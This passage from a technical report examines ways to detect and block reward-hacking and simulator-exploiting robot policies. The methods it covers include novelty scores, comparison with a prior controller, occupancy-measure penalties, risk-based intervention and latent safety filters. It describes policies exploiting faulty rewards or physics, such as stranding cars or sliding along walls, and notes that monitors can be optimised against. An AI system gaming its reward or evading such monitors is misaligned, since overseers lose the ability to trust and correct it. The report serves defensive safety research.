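The same caution applies to FIPER and FAIL-Detect, which learn what is normal from successful demonstrations or runs. If an engineer collects these in the faulty simulator, the detectors will treat sliding along the wall as normal. Successful runs on the real robot contain no such slides, so a detector trained on them might flag steering into a wall as unusual. The audit of world models for the ANYmal robot gives this some support, since the failed policies' imagined states and commands lay far from the real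 recordings. For detecting exploits, the reference data may therefore matter more than the novelty score. But a small set of real runs also leaves out many harmless situations. Römer and colleagues used ten runs per real task, and a novelty score built on so few could easily flag a good shortcut.

### Whether the warning comes before the harm

A signal that misses an exploit may still detect its consequences. Suppose a policy has learned to grip a cardboard box in a way that works only because the simulated box is rigid. The real box dents and begins to tilt at an angle that never occurred in training, so the ensemble's networks probably disagree and the novelty score rises. The monitor then detects the exploit's failure, which is useful if there is still time to act.

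A detector may have very little time to raise an alarm. A box that slips from a height of one metre hits the floor in 0.45 seconds. Xu and colleagues timed logpZO at about 0.04 seconds per step on a powerful graphics card, so it could produce roughly 11 scores during the fall. STAC, which samples 256 plans at each step, took 1.45 seconds, so the box would land before it produced a score. Adding up scores over a window reduces false alarms but delays the alarm. The prior controller also needs time to recover the grip, so an alarm at the start of the fall would probably be too late.

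The published alarm times do not show whether alarms come before the damage, because they are measured from the start of the run. In the examples that Xu and colleagues illustrate, the score jumps as a part slips out of the gripper or as two arms drop a hammer. Agia says that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. FIPER does aim to predict them, and its average alarm comes early, at 30% of the maximum run length, but some of those runs may already have gone wrong by then.

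In the corridor, the warning is likely to come after the first contact. Suppose the robot is 10 centimetres from the wall and drives towards it at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 0.25 metres per second. It approaches the wall at 0.125 metres per second and touches it after 0.8 seconds, or 80 commands. In training, the policy passed through all the states on the way before the robot began to slide, so they are unlikely to trigger an alarm. An alarm might still come before contact if the real corridor looks unfamiliar for some other reason, such as the shape of its obstacles.

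The signal may still not rise after contact, because the navigation policy's inputs do not include the robot's measured speed. At any single time step, a robot pinned against the wall and still commanding forward motion has nearly the same inputs as a simulated robot sliding past that spot. The ensemble's members can therefore keep agreeing while the robot remains stuck, and a novelty score on the same inputs stays low.

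Detecting this stall requires a comparison over time. STAC would not help even if the policy planned ahead, because a robot that keeps issuing the same command is consistent. Sentinel's video check is meant for such stalls, but its vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond. A check that needs less computation would be whether this robot's distance to the goal has changed over the past second or two. It would detect the stall soon after the collision, while the prior controller could still back the robot away from the wall.

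## Measuring disagreement with the prior controller

Uncertainty and novelty scores can stay low during an exploit the policy practised in training, but the policy's action may still differ sharply from the command of the prior controller, which never trained in the faulty simulator. The robot already computes both commands at every step, so comparing them adds almost no work. It is harder to choose a measure that rises when the commands really conflict and to decide what a high value means.

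### From a range check to KL divergence

The simplest check flags any action that the prior controller could never issue. In the 2019 system of Rana and colleagues, only the learned correction could make the speed negative. If the prior controller commands 0.3 and the correction is −0.5, the total is −0.2 and the check flags it. If the correction is −0.2, the total is 0.1, so the robot slows down and the check does not flag it. This check needs no tuning, but it would have flagged the 2019 robot's useful reversing as well as its harmful reversing. It also misses the corridor example, because a turn of −0.6 is within the prior controller's range of −1 to 1.

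The distance between the mean actions, |μ_π − μ_ψ|, depends on the current state. In the corridor it is 1.2. It does not distinguish strengthening a turn from reversing it, so a change from +0.4 to +0.9 scores the same as one from +0.25 to −0.25. The 2019 correction amplified the prior controller's turn in some stretches and opposed it in others. A monitor could count changes of direction separately. The distance also does not reflect uncertainty, so it stays at 1.2 whether the networks in the ensemble agree closely or vary widely.

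Dividing by the variances corrects this:

D² = (μ_π − μ_ψ)²/(σ_π² + σ_ψ²).

If the two commands were independent, noisy estimates of one correct action, D² would average 1. For the two conflicting thermometers in the earlier example, it is 5,000. The gap between the means of the two Gaussians also shrinks their product by a factor of exp(−D²/2). Fusion discards this evidence when it rescales the product, but D² recovers it.

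The KL divergence, which some training methods use as a penalty, compares whole distributions. For two Gaussians P and Q with means Δ apart,

D_KL(P, Q) = ½[ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²) + (σ_P² + Δ²)/σ_Q² − 1].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q measures how much more unexpected P's actions are under Q than under P, so swapping P and Q changes the result. The squared Hellinger distance, ½∫(√p − √q)² da, is symmetric and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

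The table shows these measures for the three ensembles in the corridor, with the prior controller's variance set to 0.2. The values are illustrative calculations from the formulas, not results from a published experiment.

| Measure | Policy variance 0.8 | Policy variance 0.2 | Policy variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Scaled squared distance, D² | 1.44 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
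| KL from policy to prior controller | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| KL from prior controller to policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 80 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The KL divergence from policy to prior controller barely separates the three cases. The gap between the means contributes Δ²/2σ_ψ², which uses only the prior controller's variance and is therefore 3.6 in every case. The difference in spread adds 0.8, 0 and 1.0. An ensemble whose members disagree scores nearly as high as one whose members agree on steering into the wall.

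In the other direction, the formula divides the squared gap by the policy's variance, so the gap contributes 0.9, 3.6 and 72. The score therefore rises sharply when the policy disagrees confidently, but 8 of the 80 in the last column comes from the difference in spread alone. If a policy with a variance of 0.01 proposed +0.6, the same as the prior controller, it would still score 8, more than twice the score of the middle case, where the two controllers steer in opposite directions.

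D² is the best simple choice of the five because it is zero whenever the means agree. For a robot with speed and turn commands, the monitor can add the D² values for the two commands. The weak point of D² is the prior controller's variance, since neither the variance from sensor noise, 0.001, nor the minimum of 0.2 describes how wrong that controller might be. If the monitor used the sensor-noise variance instead of the minimum, and the policy variance were 0.01, a gap of only 0.3 would score 8.2, which is higher than the table's score for the full corridor gap.

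### Discrepancy and doubt in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning were already using such comparisons to decide whether a learner or an expert should control the robot. In DAgger, an established training method, the two share control. The expert labels each state they visit with the action it would have taken, and the learner retrains on the growing set of labeled states. Letting a partly trained network control the robot is risky, so several variants add a rule for when it may act.

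*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which lets the learner steer a simulated car only while the squared difference between its steering command and the expert's is at most 0.0025. This allows a gap of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The squared gap in the corridor, 1.44, is 576 times the limit. Zhang and Cho had human experts in mind, whom a system cannot consult at every moment, so they trained a second network to predict, without asking the expert, whether the gap would exceed the limit. This network takes the learner's internal image features as input. At an early stage, it seemed to react mainly to other cars and sharp curves.

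The SafeDAgger experiments used TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a hand-written controller that knew the positions of nearby cars, while the learner had only a camera image. A learner trained only on the expert's driving did poorly alone. When the predictor handed control to the expert as necessary, the same learner drove without fault, and the expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove without fault on its own.

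A potential-field controller takes little compute, so a robot that has one can measure the policy's deviation from it directly and doesn't need a predictor for the current step. Predicting future deviations would be more useful. In one further run, Zhang and Cho trained the predictor to anticipate deviations one second ahead and saw a similar trend. In the earlier corridor calculation, the robot touched the wall after 0.8 seconds, so a one-second warning would come before contact.

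A fixed limit on the gap has a drawback. Near a wall, even a small deviation may be dangerous, while in open space a large one may be fine. *DropoutDAgger*, *DropoutDAgger* (2017)'s own method, likewise runs a decision rule at every step to choose between the two actions. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, combined two conditions. The learner acts only if

(a_learner − a_expert)² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

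where σ² is the variance of an ensemble's proposed actions. They call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule.

On a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance, the discrepancy rule alone let the learner act in scattered regions, many of them dangerous, where it and the expert happened to agree. The doubt rule kept the learner near states in the training data. Menda and colleagues fixed the limits in advance and repeated a six-round training process 30 times. Under the doubt rule, the pendulum never reached a state from which the expert could not recover. Both versions of the discrepancy rule had failures, and the stricter version had fewer failures but slowed learning.

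The doubt rule also did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where it produced a better learner for the same loss in the combined system's score. Applying both rules together always raised the combined score but improved the learner in only some settings.

These results depend on the expert avoiding danger, so that familiar states are mostly safe and doubt is a reasonable proxy for risk. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that they conflate safety with familiarity. That assumption fails for an exploit the policy has practised, because the exploit's states are familiar too. Menda and colleagues also warn that the doubt rule alone permits arbitrarily large deviations in familiar states. The discrepancy rule did worse in their tests, but of the two rules, only it would stop a practised exploit.

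In the low-variance corridor case, with τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05 (a pair tested on HalfCheetah), the policy passes the doubt rule but fails the discrepancy rule, so the prior controller takes over. It also takes over when doubt is high, whether discrepancy is low or high. An exploit monitor should record these three cases separately, because only low doubt with high discrepancy is a confident disagreement.

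Menda and colleagues point to two follow-ups. HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, includes experiments on an autonomous vehicle and a way to calibrate the limits. BAgger, by Cronrath and colleagues, is an attempt to combine the safety of an uncertainty estimate with SafeDAgger's sparing use of the expert. Both are imitation learning methods, so training is supposed to shrink the gap between learner and expert towards zero. Zhang and Cho noted that the expert's quality limits the learner's, and suggested reinforcement learning as a way to surpass the expert. A policy that surpasses its expert will break the discrepancy rule more often as it improves.

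### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether distance from a trusted policy could identify policies that exploit a faulty reward. They trained networks of different sizes to control some of the cars in a traffic simulation or to set restrictions in a simulated pandemic. One task was meant to shorten the average commute, but its reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the motorway. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road, which let the other traffic flow faster but left the car's passengers stranded.

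One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable performance. The detector ran the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, measured the distance between its action distribution and the one the trusted policy would have produced in the same state. It then scored the policy by either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these distances. Besides the Hellinger distance, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

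The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
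| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task (the 60% in the table is 59.5% before rounding). Each task also has few policies. The first has only three acceptable ones, so each accounts for a third of the comparisons. Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824, the same score a detector gets by flagging all ten policies.

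In the pandemic results, the mean did badly and the range did well, which suggests that how a monitor combines its measurements can matter as much as the distance it uses. This may be because the faulty behaviour showed up in a few large differences, which an average over 200 steps dilutes. A robot that differs from the prior controller by 1.2 for 20 steps out of 120 has the same mean distance, 0.2, as one that differs by 0.2 throughout, but its range is 1.2 rather than 0.

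This test evaluates a whole policy from completed runs, so it suits an engineer choosing which policy to install, but not a robot in a corridor that needs a result before its next command. Pan and colleagues caution that if training uses a detector's score to discourage unwanted behaviour, the policy is in effect optimised against the detector. The distance measure is therefore more trustworthy if it was not used to train the policy.

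### Small gaps that add up

All these measures compare two actions in one state, and how much the actions differ can be a poor guide to what happens next. Suppose a robot is driving at 0.25 metres per second, parallel to a wall 25 centimetres away. The policy turns it towards the wall at 0.02 radians per second, while the prior controller would drive straight. If nothing corrects the drift, the robot is 0.2 radians off course after ten seconds and touches the wall.

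If the gap is instead 1.2 radians per second but lasts only a tenth of a second before an equal turn the other way cancels it, the robot ends up about 3 millimetres to one side. SafeDAgger's limit, applied to these numbers, would allow the earlier drift that ends in a collision but stop this harmless wobble.

A potential field would stop commanding a straight line as the wall came nearer. Its push is 125 times as strong at 5 centimetres as at 25, so the gap between the two controllers' commands would grow. But in this example the robot comes within 5 centimetres of the wall only about a second before contact. Summing the signed gap over several seconds would reveal the drift sooner, and the wobble would cancel out.

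### Comparing the states that each controller visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, compare where two policies lead instead of what they do at each step. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)].

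The term 1(…) equals 1 when the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise.

They give the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. Suppose a safe policy never turns off the road, while a second policy does so with a probability of 1% at each step. Their action distributions differ by one percentage point, but the second policy has a 63% chance of going over the cliff within 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time at the bottom, compared with none for the safe policy.

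Laidlaw and colleagues use a result that links this difference to performance. If J is the return multiplied by 1 − γ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

|J(π_safe) − J(π)| ≤ Σ |μ_π(s, a) − μ_safe(s, a)|,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The limit applies to every reward function, including the one the designer meant but failed to write down. Action distance has no comparable guarantee. They prove that in some environments a tiny change in the action distribution can lose almost the entire possible return, while reaching the best policy requires a very large change.

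The guarantee assumes that both policies run in the same environment, so it covers a faulty reward but not a faulty simulator. A wall-sliding policy might visit nearly the same states as a good policy in simulation and then get stuck in a real corridor.

To test the idea, they trained policies on faulty rewards and penalized them for differing from a safe policy, with the difference measured by either actions or occupancy. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the faulty reward puts too much weight on saving insulin. A policy's actions could stay close to the safe policy's, with slightly less insulin at each decision, while the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

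The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The occupancy row uses the χ² divergence, which gives a steeper penalty than KL to states that the safe policy rarely visits.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 |
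| Safe policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Better of two action penalties | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Occupancy penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The action penalties prevented the disasters in the first row but did not really improve on the safe policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The occupancy penalty improved on the safe policy in all four tasks, but a version of it that compared only states, using the same divergence, scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than either action penalty.

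Laidlaw and colleagues also report that occupancy distance predicted much more accurately than action distance whether a policy was exploiting its reward. In the tomato task, a robot can water plants or stand by a sprinkler, where the faulty reward treats every plant as watered. The policy that goes to the sprinkler was closer to the safe policy than the best policy was when measured by actions, but farther from it when measured by occupancy.

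Occupancy is hard to use as a warning on a robot because it describes whole runs. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so software can't estimate occupancy by counting visits. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the learned policy's states and actions from the safe policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Training it requires many runs of the learned policy, which on a real robot would include the collisions that the monitor is supposed to prevent.

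Simulated runs avoid the damage but contain the simulator's faults. They could still be useful before deployment. If the policy slid along walls in simulation, the comparison would show it spending far more time against them than the prior controller did, and an engineer could then check whether the simulator handled that contact correctly.

### Why a better policy also disagrees

Every measure described here gives its lowest score to a policy that copies the prior controller, which would not be worth installing. In 2020, Rana and colleagues attributed the prior controller's lower path score in simulation to runs where it got stuck in local minima. Suppose the prior controller commands a speed of zero at a local minimum while the policy commands 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. D² is then 3.0, almost as high as in the middle corridor case, but here the policy's command is correct and falling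 back would leave the robot stuck.

The same conflict arises during training. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that keeping a policy near a safe reference hinders legitimate improvement as well as exploits. Their method uses no reference policy. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It estimates each copy's return using the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if including it lowers the estimated return. If those estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the method never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. A distance measure can't provide this guarantee, because it doesn't estimate which action is better.

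In four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while policies trained the ordinary way learned the exploits. One task gave a robot arm a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 frames. The method needs some initial experience free of exploits, but random movements were enough in the control tasks.

The method from Opryshko and colleagues would probably not stop wall-sliding. The robot receives the expected reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, so nothing triggers the check. Even if the check ran, the sliding route would score higher because it is shorter, and Opryshko and colleagues mostly used the simulator's own physics to predict what each copy would do. Their method addresses faults in the reward, whereas the prior controller's disagreement with steering into a wall doesn't depend on where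 the fault lies.

Disagreement cannot identify the better controller, but it is worth measuring because it can identify steps that deserve a more demanding check. Suppose the two controllers confidently disagree on 5% of steps, and the policy is right in 90% of those cases. Always falling back to the prior controller when they disagree would discard nine good actions for every bad one it prevented. Checking only those steps would leave the other 95% untouched. The monitor would still miss an exploit that the prior controller shares, such as pushing against a wall because the goal lies behind it.

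At 100 commands a second, a check that runs on 5% of steps can take 200 milliseconds on average. But disagreements probably come in bursts, since a robot approaching a wall, for example, stays in much the same situation for many steps. It would work better to run the check once, when a burst begins, and reuse the result until the situation changes.

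## Predicting what the proposed action will do

In the corridor, the policy's turn command can differ from the prior controller's by 1.2 whether the policy is steadying the robot or steering it into the wall. If the prior controller is in the middle of an oscillation, the policy's turn of −0.6 brings the robot back towards the centre. If the policy has learned to slide along walls, the same turn leads to contact within a second. A monitor that can predict the outcome could leave the policy in control in the first case and stop it in the second.

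The monitor could predict the action's return or risk, the robot's motion, or whether the prior controller could still bring the robot to safety. Each prediction needs a model or a dataset, and it helps only if that model or dataset does not share the fault the policy exploits.

### Comparing the value of the two actions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value network, or critic, alongside the policy. Its output Q(s, a) estimates the return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The monitor gives it the current state and the two proposed actions, then computes

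Q(s, a_π) − Q(s, a_ψ),

where a_π is the policy's action and a_ψ is the prior controller's. A positive result favours the policy.

A critic trained in the faulty simulator will rate the exploit too highly. In the earlier example, the sliding route returned 0.37 and the ordinary route 0.30, so a critic that is accurate for that simulator scores the turn into the wall 0.07 higher. On a real robot that gets stuck, the turn returns 0 and should score 0.30 lower. Training several critics doesn't help if they all learn from the same simulated rewards.

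Checking whether the critic is consistent with itself also doesn't show whether its predictions are correct. Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that a value function trained on wrong dynamics can match its own training targets while both are wrong about the real system.

The critic needs data from outside the simulator. Recordings of the prior controller driving the real robot are the easiest to collect, but a cautious controller rarely steers into walls, so the critic would have to extrapolate to the actions it needs to judge. A better data set would include short trials in which the robot executes the policy's action at low speed for a fraction of a second before the prior controller takes over. A second simulator with a different collision rule could supply more examples, but these would reveal only the faults that the two simulators don't share.

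### Intervening when an action adds risk

Predicting risk instead of return makes the data easier to label, because the engineer only has to define which states are unsafe. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, developed a method of this kind called SAILR. It uses a backup policy, which for this robot would be the prior controller ψ. Q_risk(s, a) estimates the discounted probability of an accident if the robot takes action a once and the backup policy controls it from then on. The backup policy takes over whenever

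Q_risk(s, a) − Q_risk(s, ψ) > η,

where Q_risk(s, ψ) is the risk of using the backup policy straight away and η is a threshold. The difference is called an advantage, although a high value is bad here.

This rule lets the policy depart from the prior controller when that is useful. If the prior controller has stalled at a local minimum in open space, driving forward adds no risk, so the policy keeps control, whereas a distance measure such as D² would flag the same action. The rule also works when the backup policy is itself likely to fail. Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.9 under the backup policy and 0.5 if the robot first takes the policy's action. A fixed limit on total risk would reject both options, but the advantage is −0.4, so the robot tries the policy's action.

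Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on the accident risk of the combined system:

risk ≤ Q_risk(start, ψ) + (b + η)/(1 − γ).

The first term is the estimated risk of running the backup policy from the start. The number b is the largest amount by which the risk estimate falls below what the next step implies. It is zero if the estimate is exact or consistently too cautious. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for small risks adding up over many steps. With γ = 0.99, a backup risk of 0.01, b = 0 and η = 0.0005, the limit is 0.06.

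The limit holds for any learned policy, including one that exploits a training fault, but b has to describe the real robot. If the estimate comes from a simulator where touching a wall is harmless, it stays near zero until the real robot hits a wall. In that case b is close to 1 and the limit is about 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

Much smaller errors also spoil the guarantee. An error of up to d in every risk estimate can raise b by (1 + γ)d. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 can raise the limit by 1.99, so that it no longer rules out anything. An error of 0.0005 can raise it by about 0.1. Showing by experiment alone, with 95% confidence, that a manoeuvre's accident rate is below 0.0005 would take about 6,000 independent trials without an accident, and those trials would cover only one kind of situation.

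An engineer can avoid some of this by deliberately overestimating risk. Wagener and colleagues did so in their experiments by assigning a cost that depended on the distance to the unsafe states and was never lower than the true cost. Treating all wall contact as unsafe would have a similar effect for a navigation robot and needs no crash data. That rule would not suit a robot arm whose task requires contact.

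Both experiments were simulated. In one, a point robot earned reward for following a circle quickly but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. In the other, HalfCheetah had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. SAILR caused far fewer safety violations during training than the methods it was compared with, including when Wagener and colleagues deliberately biased the model used to predict risk.

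SAILR also trains the policy to avoid interventions by giving it a reward of −1 and ending the episode whenever the backup policy takes over. A second theorem covers running the policy without the check after training. In HalfCheetah, a simple rule that predicted the link's height after a single action prevented every violation in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Policies trained with a check that planned several steps ahead stayed safe. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simple rule left some states with no permitted action, so the policy could not learn to avoid interventions there. The second theorem assumes that the environment stays the same after training, so it does not cover a move from a faulty simulator to a real corridor. The robot should therefore keep the check running.

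### Comparing predicted and measured motion

A more direct test is whether the robot moves as the simulator predicts. The inputs are the last state, the executed action and a measurement of the resulting motion. The monitor computes

z = (measured distance − predicted distance)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. Suppose the robot is touching the wall with a commanded speed of 0.25 metres per second. The simulator predicts that it slides 0.025 metres in 0.1 seconds, but the real robot is blocked and moves 0 metres. If σ is 0.005 metres, z is −5, which noise alone would almost never produce.

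Ordinary differences between simulation and reality are much smaller over such a short time. A robot slowed 20% by a low battery travels 0.020 metres instead of 0.025, which gives a z of −1. A single 0.01-second command is too short to be informative, because even a blocked robot would be only 0.0025 metres behind, or half a standard deviation.

Many robots estimate their motion by counting wheel rotations, but this count alone is not a reliable measurement. If the robot is blocked and its wheels spin against the floor, the count still indicates 0.025 metres. Comparing successive laser scans or camera images avoids this problem, but is less reliable in a long, featureless corridor, where different positions look much the same.

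Cao and Bansal tested a similar error signal in a learned world model. The model compresses each camera image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The error is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next image. Cao and Bansal trained the model on 1,500 simulated drives of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, then added a slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, while the disagreement within an ensemble of predictors stayed low throughout it, even though the predictions were wrong.

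That is useful evidence for the kind of fault that concerns this robot, because the ensemble was confident and wrong. But the error appeared only after the car had entered the slippery zone, and the car still had some distance left to avoid an obstacle. In the corridor, the simulator's predictions are correct until the robot touches the wall, so the error detects wall-sliding only after contact.

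### Comparing models before the robot acts

The monitor can warn earlier by running the proposed action through two models that treat contact differently and comparing the results. One is the training simulator. The other could be a few lines of geometry code that move the robot forward and stop it when it touches anything.

The robot in the earlier timing example starts 10 centimetres from the wall and heads towards it at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 0.25 metres per second, so it touches the wall after 0.8 seconds. The table shows how far along the corridor each model predicts the robot will be after two seconds, assuming the simulated robot slides at full speed.

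| Proposed action | Simulator that allows sliding | Model that stops on contact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive into the wall | 0.47 m | 0.17 m | 0.30 m |
| Steady the robot and drive straight | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0 m |

The gap between the two controllers' commands could be 1.2 in both rows, but a better action works under either collision rule, while the exploit works only in the simulator that allows sliding. A large difference between the two models' predictions means the action's success depends on an assumption that somebody should check. The difference doesn't show which model is right. An engineer who knows that robots stop at walls could use the simpler model alone.

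The prediction has to extend beyond the contact, because the two models predict the same robot position after half a second and positions only 5 centimetres apart after one second. Longer predictions accumulate ordinary errors, so the models eventually differ on harmless actions too. The monitor also has to predict the policy's commands after the first one by running the policy on simulated laser scans.

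The comparison fails when the models share the fault. Neural networks trained on the same recordings are especially likely to do so, as the low ensemble disagreement in the slippery zone shows. A hand-written contact rule is cruder than any of them, but there is no reason to expect it to share their errors.

### Whether the robot can still stop

A safety check tests whether the robot could still avoid unsafe states after taking the policy's proposed action. Its inputs are the current state, the proposed action, a model of the robot's motion and a list of unsafe states. The check does not need to establish whether the action is better than the prior controller's.

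The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes two kinds of reachable set that serve this purpose. The forward reachable set contains every state the system could reach from its starting state. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe. The backward reachable set contains every state from which the system could reach an unsafe one, so a robot outside this set is safe.

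Stopping distance gives a simple example. A robot moving at speed v, with a reaction time τ and a braking deceleration a, needs

d_stop = vτ + v²/2a

to come to rest. Suppose τ is 0.1 seconds and a is 0.5 metres per second squared. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs 0.025 + 0.0625 = 0.0875 metres. If braking is its only way to avoid a wall straight ahead, the backward reachable set consists of all states in which the wall is closer than d_stop. A robot that can also turn away may have more room, so the calculation errs on the side of caution.

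In the corridor, the wall is 0.20 metres away along the robot's path. The check lets the policy drive towards it for 0.45 seconds, covering 0.1125 metres, and then intervenes 0.35 seconds before the robot would hit it. The check allows the steadying turn throughout, because that path doesn't lead to the wall.

A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. It is a function h(s) that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Here h can be the distance to the wall along the path minus d_stop. An action is acceptable if

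h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ)h(s),

where s′ is the predicted next state and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above and every action satisfies the inequality, h never becomes negative. A smaller κ makes the robot slow down earlier. At first h is 0.1125 metres, and driving at full speed for 0.1 seconds lowers it to 0.0875. With κ = 0.5, h may fall to 0.056, so the action is acceptable. With κ = 0.2, it may fall only to 0.09, so the robot has to slow down immediately.

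Deriving h by hand is practical for a wheeled robot but harder for an arm or a walking robot, so researchers often train a neural network to represent it. Manganaris and colleagues warn that such a network may not have the required property everywhere. The network may be unable to represent a valid function, or training may have checked the inequality only at sampled states. Some methods follow training with a formal proof or a search for counterexamples.

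A predictive safety filter plans ahead instead of using a fixed function. Wagener and colleagues list Wabersich and Zeilinger's version among control-theoretic approaches to safe learning. In outline, the filter searches for a short plan that begins with the policy's action, avoids unsafe states and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as at rest. If it finds one, the robot executes the action and stores the rest of the plan. Otherwise, the robot follows the plan stored at the previous step.

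For the robot described here, the prior controller could supply the rest of the plan. The monitor would simulate the policy's action followed by a few seconds of the prior controller, and reject the action if the simulated robot hit anything. The simulation is needed because the prior controller isn't safe from every state. A potential field drove CARMEL into a corridor wall, and a policy could leave this robot at a speed or angle from which its prior controller would also steer it into a wall.

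These checks can stop a harmful exploit without identifying it as one. The stopping-distance check rejects a drive into the wall whether the policy learned it from a collision fault or the robot is lost. Because the check responds only to predicted harm, it misses exploits whose harm is not in the model. If the floor is slippery and the real deceleration is 0.25 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.15 metres to stop. A filter that still uses 0.0875 metres brakes too late, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.18 metres per second. The robot in Rana and colleagues' 2019 paper would have defeated the check in another way. As it reversed, the distance measured by its forward-facing scanner grew, so h would have risen while the robot backed into a wall.

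### Safety filters inside learned world models

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends this reasoning to complicated motion and outside disturbances. It treats control as a game between the robot and an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance, and computes a value V(s) for every state. In the simpler version that recent world-model filters use, V is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter executes the policy's action if the predicted next state satisfies V(s′) > δ, for a small margin δ, and otherwise executes the safest action it has found.

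The traditional calculation divides the state space into a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million cells for three dimensions and a trillion for six. The calculation also needs equations for the robot's motion or an accurate simulator. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) replaces the equations or simulator with a learned world model, so that a robot with cameras can avoid failures such as spilling a liquid. One of its latent states has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the value is only an approximation.

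A filter of this kind inherits the world model's mistakes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car and two forbidden regions. The training data contained no drives into one of them. When given such a drive, the world model predicted that the car would jump out of the region to a safe position, so the filter would have approved the drive.

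Seo and colleagues therefore count a highly uncertain prediction as a failure in itself. They measure uncertainty by how much the members of an ensemble disagree about the next latent state, given the current state and action. Testing only whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss the problem with the imagined car, because its final position was ordinary and only the jump to it was suspicious. They report that the filter avoided both known and unseen hazards in simulation and on a real robot arm, in tasks that included pulling blocks from a Jenga tower.

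This addresses missing experience but not a prediction that all the networks get wrong in the same way. In the slippery zone built by Cao and Bansal, the filter from Seo and colleagues let the car collide. Cao and Bansal instead draw a ball around the predicted latent state, with a radius based on recent measured prediction errors, and their filter uses the lowest safety value inside the ball. As the error rose in the slippery zone, the ball grew, the lowest value fell, and the filter steered the car away in time. They also report fewer failures than earlier filters in their larger simulated and hardware tests.

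Their method adjusts the radius so that the error exceeds it on roughly a chosen fraction of steps, α. They prove that, with high probability, the actual fraction is at most

α + α_traj + r_T,

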